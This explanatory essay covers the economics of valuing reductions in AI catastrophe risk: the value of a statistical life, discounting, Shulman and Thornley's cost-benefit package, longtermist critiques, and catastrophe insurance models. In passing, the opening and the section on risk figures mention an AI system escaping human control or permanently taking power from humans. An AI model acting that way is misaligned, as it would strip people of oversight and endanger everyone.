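# How much is it worth spending to reduce AI catastrophe risk, and how much is spent?

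## How economists put a price on a small risk of death

Many of the people who build and study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause a catastrophe. In the paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones describes two ways this might happen. People could use AI to do deliberate harm, for example by inventing a virus far deadlier than smallpox, or an AI system much more capable than humans could escape human control. The worst case is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The economic models of AI risk deal mostly with extinction.

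Spending money can probably lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by paying for research on controlling AI systems, testing, security and government oversight. But the same money could go to hospitals or schools, or people could keep it, so the question is how much is worth spending. Governments already face this question with road barriers and air pollution, and US agencies answer it by putting a dollar figure on small reductions in the chance of dying. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the same figure.

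### The value of a statistical life

Economists price small risks of death using the value of a statistical life (VSL). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives an example in its guidance page *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own chance of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. This would prevent one death in the group on average, though nobody could tell whose. The VSL is the total the group would pay, $100 × 100,000 = $10 million. Dividing one person's $100 by the 0.00001 reduction in that person's risk gives the same answer.

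Economists price a small risk of death by studying how people trade money against danger. Much of the evidence comes from wages. If two jobs need the same skills, but one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 of its workers each year and pays $1,000 a year more, workers who take the dangerous job accept $1,000 for that extra risk. This implies a VSL of $10 million. Purchases of safer cars and bike helmets also show how much people will pay to reduce risk, as Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) note in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. Researchers also use surveys to ask people what they would pay for a stated fall in risk. EPA's default value rests on 26 studies, of which 21 are about wages and five are surveys.

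A VSL is not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. EPA has proposed the term "value of mortality risk reduction" because the usual name sounds like a demand to trade money for a life. A VSL also does not measure lost earnings. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, distinguish it from the older "human capital" method, which counts only the production the economy loses when someone dies and leaves out the enjoyment of being alive.

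The VSL also depends on how much people have to spend. In estimates prepared for the World Health Organization, Pega and colleagues start from a US VSL of about 156 times income per head and apply the same ratio elsewhere. Their world average for 2024 is 3.76 million international dollars (dollars adjusted for differences in local prices), a little over a quarter of the US figure. It is lower because incomes are lower, not because some lives matter less. An AI catastrophe could kill people everywhere, and multiplying the US value by the world's population would greatly overstate what the world could pay to prevent one.

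### Current US values

Jones uses $10 million, which is now low compared with the values US agencies use. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses almost the same central value, $14.1 million for 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The width of that range shows how imprecise these estimates are. EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of each analysis.

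In its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), a document on gas turbines, EPA stopped putting dollar values on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. Its general guidance, updated later the same month, still recommends the $7.4 million VSL, although some news coverage that year gave the impression that the agency had abandoned the VSL. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) overstated the change by describing it as replacing a value of about $11.7 million per person with zero. The change covers only two pollutants, and an EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that the agency still considers the effects on health. EPA gave uncertainty in the estimates as its reason for the change. Hubbell and Krupnick reject that reason, pointing out that the agency still reported costs in dollars, although those are uncertain too.

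### From a 1% risk to a yearly sum

If a person has a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and the VSL is $10 million, removing that risk is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to them. US GDP per person was $90,012 in 2025, according to FRED's *Gross domestic product per capita* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. This implies that the average American would pay more than a year's worth of GDP per person to remove the risk. With the HHS value, the amount is $141,000, or more than a year and a half's worth.

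The $100,000 can exceed a year's GDP per head because it is a one-off price for keeping the rest of one's life, which for an average American is around 40 years. To compare it with annual spending, one has to spread it over the years in which people could pay to reduce the risk. Over 20 years it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 5.6% of GDP per head, and over ten years to $10,000, or about 11%. Jones does the same and arrives at roughly 5–10% of income a year. Comparing one year of actual spending with the whole one-off value would make the shortfall look ten or twenty times too large.

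Timing matters in another way. Economists usually count a benefit for less the further off it lies, a practice called discounting. At a rate of 3% a year, a benefit that arrives in 20 years counts for 1/1.03²⁰, or about 55%, of the same benefit today. The rate makes a large difference to distant risks:

| Yearly discount rate | Present value of a $100,000 benefit 20 years away |
|---|---|
| 1% | about $82,000 |
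| 2% | about $67,000 |
| 3% | about $55,000 |
| 7% | about $26,000 |

Jones values each year at 0.99 of the one before, which is close to the top row. HHS uses discount rates of 3% and 7%, which come from federal guidance issued in 2003. A 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and cut the 3% rate to 2%, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The White House budget office withdrew that revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. An analyst who uses the 7% rate will value protection against a catastrophe in 20 years at less than a third of what Jones would.

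### Why an extra dollar matters less to the rich

One reason for discounting is impatience. Another is that people will probably be richer later, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. A number called risk aversion, written θ (theta), measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. In the standard formula, that value is proportional to 1/cᶿ, where c is consumption. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar if θ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if θ is 2.

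When θ is above 1, utility, the economist's measure of how well off a person is, has an upper limit. With θ = 2, utility equals a constant minus 1/c, where c is consumption. Raising consumption from one unit to two adds half a unit of utility, and any further increase, however large, adds less than another half. A person who already lives comfortably then has little to gain from more goods and a great deal to lose by dying. This raises the amount a rich society would pay for safety, and it makes θ one of the most important assumptions in the models of AI risk. Jones sets θ at 2, but the evidence does not settle its value. *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* (Hammitt, 2020) reports that estimates start at around 1 and that many are above 5.

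### Large risks

A VSL is a rate that holds for small changes in risk. EPA rules typically change a person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 1,000 at most. A 1% risk is ten times that, and some estimates of AI risk are higher still. As people spend more on safety, they have less money left for everything else, so they will pay less for each further reduction in risk. Multiplying the VSL by a large risk therefore overstates what they would pay. *Calculating the economic value of non-marginal mortality risk reductions* (Cardoso and Dahis, 2024) makes the same objection to the usual public health calculation.

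Hammitt calculated how much a person with $60,000 to spend and a VSL of $10 million would pay to reduce their risk of death, assuming that the VSL falls in proportion to their remaining wealth. For a reduction of 1 in 10,000, the person would pay $992, close to the $1,000 found by multiplying the VSL by the reduction in risk. For 1 in 1,000, they would pay $9,210 rather than $10,000. For 1 in 100, they would pay about $48,600, less than half of the $100,000 that multiplication gives. This last payment drops to $31,100 if the VSL falls faster as wealth shrinks, at the high end of existing estimates. Hammitt doubts that even these sums are realistic. American households with an income of about $60,000 spend about $54,000 a year, including $18,600 on housing, and could hardly find $48,000 for safety.

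Much of the gap comes from assuming that the person can draw on only one year's income. If they can draw on 20 years of the same income ($1.2 million) instead of $60,000, Hammitt's formula gives a payment of about $95,000 for removing a 1% risk, close to the $100,000 that multiplication gives. Multiplication is therefore a tolerable shortcut for a 1% risk that people can pay off over two decades, but not for a 10% risk, for which it gives $1 million and the same formula gives about $655,000.

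A value estimated from ordinary jobs and purchases may also not apply to extinction at all. Hammitt thinks people may pay more to avoid risks that they dread or that could kill many at once, but finds only weak evidence of how much more. Cameron argues in *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* that the search for a single VSL is misguided, because what people will give up depends on the kind of risk and on who faces it. The usual calculation also leaves out future generations.

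### Willingness to pay and the optimal budget

The $100,000 above is a willingness to pay (WTP), the most that people would give up for a stated fall in risk, in this case its complete removal. Spending more than that to remove the risk would not be worthwhile. Even with a perfect VSL, we would still need to know how much a real programme reduces the risk for a given amount of money before deciding how much to spend.

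Suppose a country of one million people faces a one-off 1% chance that everyone will die. The expected loss is 10,000 lives. At $10 million per life, and ignoring the correction for large risks, the country's willingness to pay (WTP) to remove the danger is $100 billion, which is more than its yearly GDP if it is as rich as the United States. Now suppose the only known safety programme costs $1 billion and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.999%. It prevents ten expected deaths, worth $100 million, so each dollar buys ten cents' worth of safety. The country should spend nothing on this programme, even though its WTP to remove the whole danger is still $100 billion.

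Suppose instead that researchers find better programmes, and that the country starts with the most effective:

| Spending | Risk removed (percentage points) | Expected deaths prevented | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | 0.10 | 1,000 | $10 billion |
| Second $1 billion | 0.03 | 300 | $3 billion |
| Third $1 billion | 0.01 | 100 | $1 billion |
| Fourth $1 billion | 0.003 | 30 | $0.3 billion |

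At the optimal budget, one more dollar buys risk reduction worth exactly one dollar. Here that budget is $3 billion, a small fraction of the willingness to pay. The optimal budget can also be zero, as it is in about a third of Jones's simulations, where the risk is small or money does little to reduce it.

A policy can pass a cost-benefit test without being optimal. Under EPA's definition, a policy passes if its total benefits exceed its total costs, so that the winners could in principle compensate the losers. All four programmes together would pass easily, with $14.3 billion of benefits for $4 billion, even though the last billion is mostly wasted. Adding up every project that passes on its own does not give the optimal budget either. Two projects may guard against the same danger, so the second adds little once the first is in place, and a list of known projects leaves out any that nobody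 has thought of yet.

Economists would expect actual spending to fall short of the optimal budget because protection from extinction is a public good, meaning that nobody can exclude people who did not pay for it, and protecting one person does not reduce anyone else's protection. In the invented country, the first billion dollars buys $10 billion of safety, or $10,000 per person. If a company with 1,000 owners and staff spent that billion, they would receive only $10 million of the benefit, so the company would do better to keep its money. Fear of lawsuits or of losing customers gives AI companies some reason to spend on safety, but not enough to make them count the harm to everyone else. Jones writes of "huge externalities", meaning costs that fall on outsiders, and thinks the result without government action is almost certainly inefficient. A government can get around the problem within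 its own country by taxing everyone who benefits, but if it counts only its own citizens, it still has too little reason to protect foreigners.

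## A government cost-benefit test for preventing catastrophes

In 2004 the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, which applied cost-benefit analysis to disasters that could end civilisation. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a long review of the book, sets out Posner's calculations and criticises most of them. Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion by taking six billion deaths, doubling the number to allow for people who would never be born, and valuing each life at $50,000. He then divided annual government spending on preventing a disaster by the disaster's cost, which gives the yearly probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. If the real probability is much higher, Posner argued, society should spend more.

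Governments were spending about $4 million a year on asteroids. That equals the expected yearly loss from human extinction if its yearly probability is about 1 in 150 million, which is close to scientists' estimates for an asteroid ten kilometres across. A two-kilometre asteroid might kill 1.5 billion people. The spending would equal the expected loss from such an asteroid if its yearly probability were about 1 in 750 million, but the estimate was 1 in 250,000, so Posner wanted more money for finding asteroids. He reached similar conclusions about climate change and bioterrorism. He set superintelligent machines aside because he thought they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat.

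Posner valued a life at $2 million for the smaller asteroid but at only $50,000 for extinction, because he cut the value about a hundredfold for probabilities below one in a million. Parson found no good reason for the cut, since people's willingness to pay already shrinks in proportion to the risk. Absurdly, the cut also makes the loss from killing a quarter of humanity $3 quadrillion, five times the loss from killing everyone. Parson also objected that Posner compared total spending with the total expected loss and left out what further spending would achieve, which determines the optimal budget.

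Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost of a programme against extinction-level asteroids. He assumed that it would be 50% effective, as AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* notes, and he counted the value of all future human lives. But he also wrote that ordinary values of a statistical life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity were going to die out within a generation (quoted in RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?*, 2020).

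### The package and its cost

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use cost-benefit analysis to ask whether the US government should pay for a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
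|---|---|
| Pandemic and biodefence measures from the Biden administration's 2023 budget | $176.4 billion |
| A "Nucleic Acid Observatory" that would look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |
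| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion. Biology accounts for 94% of the itemised money and AI for about 3%, or $10 billion. The AI money would pay for research on making powerful systems do what people intend, studies of how neural networks work inside, and work on rules and institutions. The $10 billion is a round guess rather than the cost of a worked-out programme.

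### The central sum

The calculation has five steps.

1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five billion of fewer than nine billion people, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
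3. Across 330 million Americans, this prevents 0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500 expected deaths.
4. At $7 million per statistical life, those deaths are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The government pays at the start and the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰, or $646 billion.

The benefit is 1.6 times the cost. For each American, the package would cost about $1,200 and buy safety worth about $1,960. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and the rest to children born during the decade. Counting only Americans already alive, the benefit is $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

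Most of these inputs make the package look worse than the authors think it is. The $7 million comes from the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, which had a central value of $11.8 million, and 7% is the highest discount rate in federal guidance. With the central value, a 3% rate and the authors' best guess of a 0.5-percentage-point fall in risk, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. Hammitt's correction for large risks hardly matters here, because each person's risk falls by only about 1 in 1,800.

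The case for the package is weaker if the government values years of life the way health economists often do. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, the 0.1-point reduction is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often use for medical treatments, it is worth about half that, and the package as a whole fails the test. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it for inflation since the mid-1990s. Their objection is fair, but the margin is still thin when the other inputs are at their most cautious.

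### The risk figures and the assumed effect

The five steps use only the fall in risk, but the level of risk determines whether a fall of 0.1 percentage points is believable. Shulman and Thornley take their figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, this comes to 1.85% per decade. The package would then need to remove about a twentieth of the risk, but it would need to remove half if the real risk were 0.2% per decade.

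Ord's figures do not quite fit this use. An AI system could permanently take power from humans without killing five billion of them. Ord would count this as an existential catastrophe, but it would not cause the deaths that Shulman and Thornley put a value on. The nuclear figure depends on a famine after the war, and Shulman thinks such a famine is less likely than the study he and Thornley cite implies, though he still expects billions of deaths. The pandemic figure is too low for this use, since a pandemic could kill five billion people and leave survivors who rebuild, which Ord would not count as an existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley also concede that the danger from AI and pandemics may peak more than a decade from now.

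The package's assumed effect is less well supported than the risk figures. Shulman and Thornley claim that if we imagine a huge number of worlds consistent with everything we know about our own, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This is a judgement, and they do not model how each measure would work. Their best guess, a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, is much bolder because it would remove more than a quarter of the total risk.

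One way to test a guess like this is to find the break-even risk reduction, the smallest fall in risk that would justify the cost. With the cautious inputs, the $400 billion package breaks even at about 0.062 percentage points. It would still pass if its effect were a third smaller than assumed, but not if it were half as large. With an $11.8 million VSL and a 3% discount rate, the break-even reduction falls to about 0.025 percentage points, so the package would roughly break even with a quarter of the assumed effect.

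The AI measures alone would cost $10 billion. At the same cautious values, they break even if they lower the risk of catastrophe by only about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of AI risk, 10% per century, is roughly 1% per decade, so the measures would pay for themselves by removing about 1/700 of that risk. This is a strong case for spending the first $10 billion, but it doesn't show whether spending another $10 billion would be worthwhile.

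Shulman and Thornley give a separate argument for the biological measures, which cost 30 times as much. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion the measures cost. Pandemics this bad have occurred about once a century, so the yearly risk is about 1%, and the measures would have to cut it by about a fifth to justify their cost. This risk estimate is based on a historical record, which doesn't exist for AI catastrophe.

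### Counting only Americans

A 0.1-percentage-point fall in the risk of losing five billion people prevents five million expected deaths, fewer than 4% of them American. Shulman and Thornley count only the American deaths because they want a result that even a selfish American taxpayer could accept. But they think there is a case for including foreigners, and point out that the Biden administration counted harm to other countries when it estimated the damage from carbon dioxide.

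The benefit would be much larger if it included people in every country. The world has about 25 times as many people as the United States and an average VSL a little over a quarter of the American one, so its total willingness to pay would be six or seven times America's. Some measures that are too expensive for one country would therefore be worthwhile for a group. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, the United States should not pay for it alone, but several countries could sensibly share the cost.

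Getting governments to share the cost may be difficult. Each can hope that the others will pay, as the Australian minister Andrew Leigh said in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026).

### Why leave out future generations?

Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, often give a different reason for preventing extinction, which is that the future could contain an enormous number of people. If their lives would be good, and if it is better for more good lives to exist, then extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive. Posner applied a very modest version of this idea when he doubled the death toll.

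Shulman and Thornley reject the argument as a guide for democratic governments because it "overshoots", justifying extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. RealClearScience reports a calculation that values all present and future lives at $50,000 each, which puts the cost of extinction at $150 quintillion. On that basis, spending up to $750 trillion a year to prevent an asteroid strike would make sense, though that is more than nine times the size of the world economy. A government that followed such reasoning might build sealed colonies whose residents could never leave, pay scientists large salaries to avoid slightly risky research, and cut pensions and medical care to fund it all. Voters would remove that government, and Shulman and Thornley think the voters would be right to object.

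Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments would lose little by stopping at the ordinary cost-benefit test. Many of the best measures for protecting the distant future, including AI safety work, already pass the test because they would save people alive today. Further measures would do less, since they would often guard against the same danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, adding the other would remove only a quarter of a point. The mechanism is plausible, but Shulman and Thornley do not measure how quickly returns fall in practice, so their claim that the ordinary test would provide "almost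 as much" safety remains a guess.

Ord disputed the charge of overshooting when a draft appeared online. He pointed out that many moral views treat extinction as especially bad without relying on huge future populations. For example, someone might feel bound not to break a chain of 10,000 generations. He also argued that caring equally about people in all periods does not commit anyone to unlimited sacrifice. Most people think everyone matters equally regardless of race or birthplace, yet they accept limits on what a government may force some to give up for others. Ord also didn't think longtermists were asking for anything extreme. His book suggests raising spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, from less than a thousandth of a percent of world output, with 1% as a possible long-term target. He thought this was close to the $400 billion package, which is about 2% of a year's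 US GDP.

The authors replied that they had meant only the best-known longtermist argument, which rests on the size of the future population, and agreed that other longtermist arguments need not call for too much spending. They still objected that a government has to know how much risk reduction per billion dollars justifies funding a measure, and that appeals to past generations or moral limits do not supply that number. They added that the $400 billion would be spent over ten years, and that $40 billion a year is only about 0.13% of current US GDP, so Ord's long-term target is several times more ambitious than their package. Ord seems right that longtermism can accept limits on sacrifice, but the authors are right that someone would still have to set those limits.

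### Thorstad's critique

The huge figures that cause the overshoot may be wrong. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, disputes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom multiplies the cut by 10¹⁶ possible future lives, spread over a billion years. Thorstad objects that this works only for cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in those billion years. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to lower its risk to about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%. Small cuts in cumulative risk therefore require very large cuts in the risk per century, including in centuries that people today can hardly influence.

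A second mistake is to ignore background risk. Preventing a pandemic adds fewer future lives if something else is likely to destroy humanity soon afterwards. Thorstad applies this to an earlier estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme, which in one model cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. With a 20% risk per century from all sources, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000. If we also assume that the programme lowers risk only in the present century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000.

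The third mistake concerns population. Birth rates are falling, and according to one projection that Thorstad cites, no more than 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) also uses standard population models to dispute that preventing extinction deserves special priority. If these projections are right, counting future people would multiply the stakes by perhaps four or five, and the demand for extreme sacrifice would largely disappear.

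None of this changes Shulman and Thornley's calculation much. They already use the risk over a single decade, and nearly all the life-years they count belong to people who are alive now or will be born within ten years. Background risk matters a little, because an American saved from one catastrophe might die in another. At 20% per century, it would shorten an average remaining life of 40 years by only about 4%, whereas it raised the cost of the biosecurity programme several hundredfold.

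### Altruistic willingness to pay

A cost-benefit test can still take account of future generations by counting what people alive today would pay to help them. This is part of what Shulman and Thornley call altruistic willingness to pay, which is what citizens would give up to uphold their moral commitments. They take the idea from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that regulators should count this willingness to pay as a benefit. US agencies have sometimes done so. When the Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to public buildings, it considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do.

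The money would go to "pure longtermist goods", which do little for the present generation but improve humanity's prospects. The main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on these goods, which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough for extensive refuges. Longtermists who want the government to spend more would have to persuade their fellow citizens to value the future more highly. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should accept this limit in private lobbying as well as in public, partly because other people would otherwise have reason to distrust them.

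A standard objection to counting altruism in this way is that if people care about others' costs as well as their benefits, the two can cancel out, and too much spending will pass a test that includes only the benefits. Shulman and Thornley reply that future people will not pay for refuges built today, so there are no costs to them to subtract.

The size of the payment is much less certain. The $5 is an illustration, and the paper cites no survey of what people would pay. It cites a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Such large shifts in response to wording suggest that longtermists could persuade people, but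 they also make it hard to choose a figure for a government budget.

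## Catastrophe prevention valued as insurance

Households pay more for fire insurance than they lose to fires on average, because losing a house hurts far more than paying a modest sum every year. Economists can value protection against a catastrophe in the same way, by finding the largest share of consumption, w, that people would give up to eliminate the risk. This share is their willingness to pay (WTP).

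Take a single period in which everyone consumes one unit and risk aversion, θ, is 2, so that utility is a constant minus 1/c. There is a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys a fraction b of consumption. If people live with the threat, the average value of 1/c is 0.99 + 0.01/(1−b). If they pay the premium and the threat disappears, they consume 1−w for certain. At the highest premium worth paying, the two are equally good:

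1/(1−w) = 0.99 + 0.01/(1−b)

If the disaster would destroy half of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.01 and w is about 1%. The expected loss is only 0.5%, so people would pay twice what they stand to lose on average. The gap widens quickly for worse disasters:

| Consumption lost | Expected loss | Premium if θ = 1 | Premium if θ = 2 | Premium if θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
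| 90% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 8.3% | 29% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 4.5% | 50% | 90% |

The expected loss barely changes between the last two rows, but with θ = 2 the premium rises from 8% to 50%. As b approaches 100%, 1/(1−b) grows without limit, and so does the utility loss. The premium therefore approaches 100% of consumption, even when the probability of catastrophe is tiny. With θ = 2, people would give up half their consumption to remove a one-in-a-million chance of being left with a millionth of it.

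### The dismal theorem

Nobody knows how bad a disaster would be, so the premium also depends on how likely the worst outcomes are. Suppose the 1% disaster leaves people with a random share of their consumption, and the chance of keeping less than any given share z is z raised to the power 1.01. On average they lose half, as in the first row of the table, but the premium rises from 1% to 50%. Almost all of the increase comes from the small chance of losing nearly everything. If the power is 1 or less, the expected utility loss is infinite and the premium is all of consumption.

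Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the probability of rare catastrophes may shrink only slowly as the outcomes get worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. Analysts have little evidence about how widely the outcomes are spread, so they have to average over many possible spreads, which leaves more probability on extreme outcomes than a single best guess would. New data help, but not enough to rule out the extremes. If the utility function has no lower limit, a fat enough tail makes the expected loss infinite, a result Weitzman called the "dismal theorem".

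The economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem holds only if the tail is sufficiently fat and the utility function treats near-zero consumption as almost infinitely bad. People who accept small risks every day do not behave as if it were that bad. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, pointed out that if there is a limit to how bad things can get, a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one. Weitzman replied to Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its particular mathematics.

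That reading seems right. An infinite premium is useless for setting a budget, since it would apply equally to asteroids, pandemics and AI, and nobody can spend everything on each of them. But the theorem shows that the amount worth spending can depend almost entirely on what an analyst assumes about the worst outcomes, where there is the least evidence.

People accept small risks of death in return for higher wages, so they do not treat death as infinitely bad. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which reflects such choices, to express how bad death is in terms of lost consumption. They take the VSL to be about seven times a person's lifetime consumption, near the middle of existing estimates. With θ = 2, death is then as bad as losing seven-eighths of one's consumption for life.

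Putting b = 7/8 into the formula gives a premium of 6.5% for removing a 1% chance of death. Lifetime consumption for an average American is about $1.6 million, so the premium is roughly $105,000, close to the $100,000 found earlier by multiplying a $10 million VSL by the risk. The choice of θ now hardly matters, because the VSL already determines how bad death is. The premium is 6.3% with θ = 3 and 6.2% with θ = 4.

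### Premiums for economic disasters

Economists have made detailed estimates of such premiums for disasters that destroy wealth. Robert Barro studied the economic collapses of the twentieth century, most of them connected with the two world wars and the Great Depression, and estimated a 1.5% to 2% chance each year of GDP per head falling by at least 15%. In *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (2009), he then built a model with a 1.7% yearly chance of disaster, an average fall of 29% and a θ of 4. These values can explain why investors demand much higher returns on shares than on safe bonds, since shares do badly in a disaster.

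Barro found that people would give up about 20% of GDP every year to be free of such disasters, compared with about 1.5% to be free of ordinary booms and recessions. The expected loss is only about 0.5% of GDP in any one year, but losses in the model are permanent, so they accumulate. This probably makes the 20% figure too high, since Martin and Pindyck cite evidence that countries have on average regained about half of the output they lost.

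Pindyck and Wang (2009), in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, inferred the risk of catastrophe from American financial data for 1947 to 2008, because counting past disasters does not help with dangers that have no precedent. If investors fear sudden losses, that fear should affect how share prices move and the extra return that shares offer. They chose the frequency and size of shocks that best fitted the variability and lopsidedness of share returns and how often extreme returns occurred. They then used the extra return on shares to estimate θ at 3.1.

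In the resulting model, a shock destroys some of the country's capital about every 1.4 years, usually a small amount. Capital here includes skills and know-how as well as buildings and machines, and is worth about 12 times a year's consumption. Pindyck and Wang calculated what it would cost to insure against shocks above a given size, and compared this with the expected loss:

| Smallest loss covered | Yearly chance of such a loss | Premium, as a share of yearly consumption | Expected loss, as a share of yearly consumption | Premium divided by expected loss |
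|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of capital | 6.2% | 17.4% | 10.5% | 1.7 |
| 15% | 1.7% | 7.3% | 3.8% | 1.9 |
| 25% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 2.8 |
| 35% | 0.003% | 0.07% | 0.015% | 4.4 |

The last column rises with the size of the loss, as in the one-period example. Pindyck and Wang also asked what permanent tax on consumption people would accept if the money could prevent any shock from destroying more than a certain share of capital. People would accept a tax of about 2.4% to cap losses at 20%, about 7% to cap them at 15%, and around 50% to eliminate the shocks altogether. Pindyck and Wang do not estimate what such protection would cost.

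The data include no sudden loss of 10% or more, so the figures for catastrophes are extrapolations from much smaller shocks. The extrapolation is unusable for AI. Extending the formula to a loss of 99% of capital gives a yearly chance of less than 1 in 10⁴⁶, but this reflects the shape of the curve that Pindyck and Wang chose and is not evidence that AI is safe. Their estimates support paying a good deal to avoid large economic disasters, but we cannot use them to calculate the premium for avoiding extinction.

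### Several catastrophes at once

AI is only one of several possible catastrophes, and adding up a separate premium for each would overstate what people would pay to avoid them all. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) illustrates this with two disasters, each certain to halve consumption at some future date unless prevented. With θ = 2, people would give up 33% of their consumption to prevent one disaster if it were the only threat. If both threaten, they would give up 40% to prevent either one alone, because the other will leave them poorer and make their remaining consumption more valuable to them. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both, less than the 80% reached by adding the two separate amounts.

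Suppose that preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since 35% is less than the 40% that preventing the disaster is worth. But after paying for one, people have so much less to live on that the second is no longer worth its cost, so they do best by preventing exactly one.

Martin and Pindyck derive a general rule, which they sum up as "benefits add but costs multiply". It requires converting both into utility. With θ = 2, a WTP of w becomes a benefit B = w/(1−w), and a cost of τ, also a share of consumption, becomes K = τ/(1−τ). Society should then choose the set of disasters to prevent that gives the highest value of

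(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

In one example, people would pay up to half their consumption to prevent disaster A, and preventing it would cost a third. They would pay up to three-eighths to prevent each of disasters B and C, and preventing each would cost a fifth.

| Disasters prevented | 1 + benefits | Product of costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
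| A only | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| A, B and C | 3.2 | 2.34 | 1.37 |
| B and C | 2.2 | 1.56 | 1.41 |

If society can prevent only one disaster, it should prevent Disaster A, but the best overall plan does not include preventing A. Starting with the worst danger and working down can therefore give the wrong answer.

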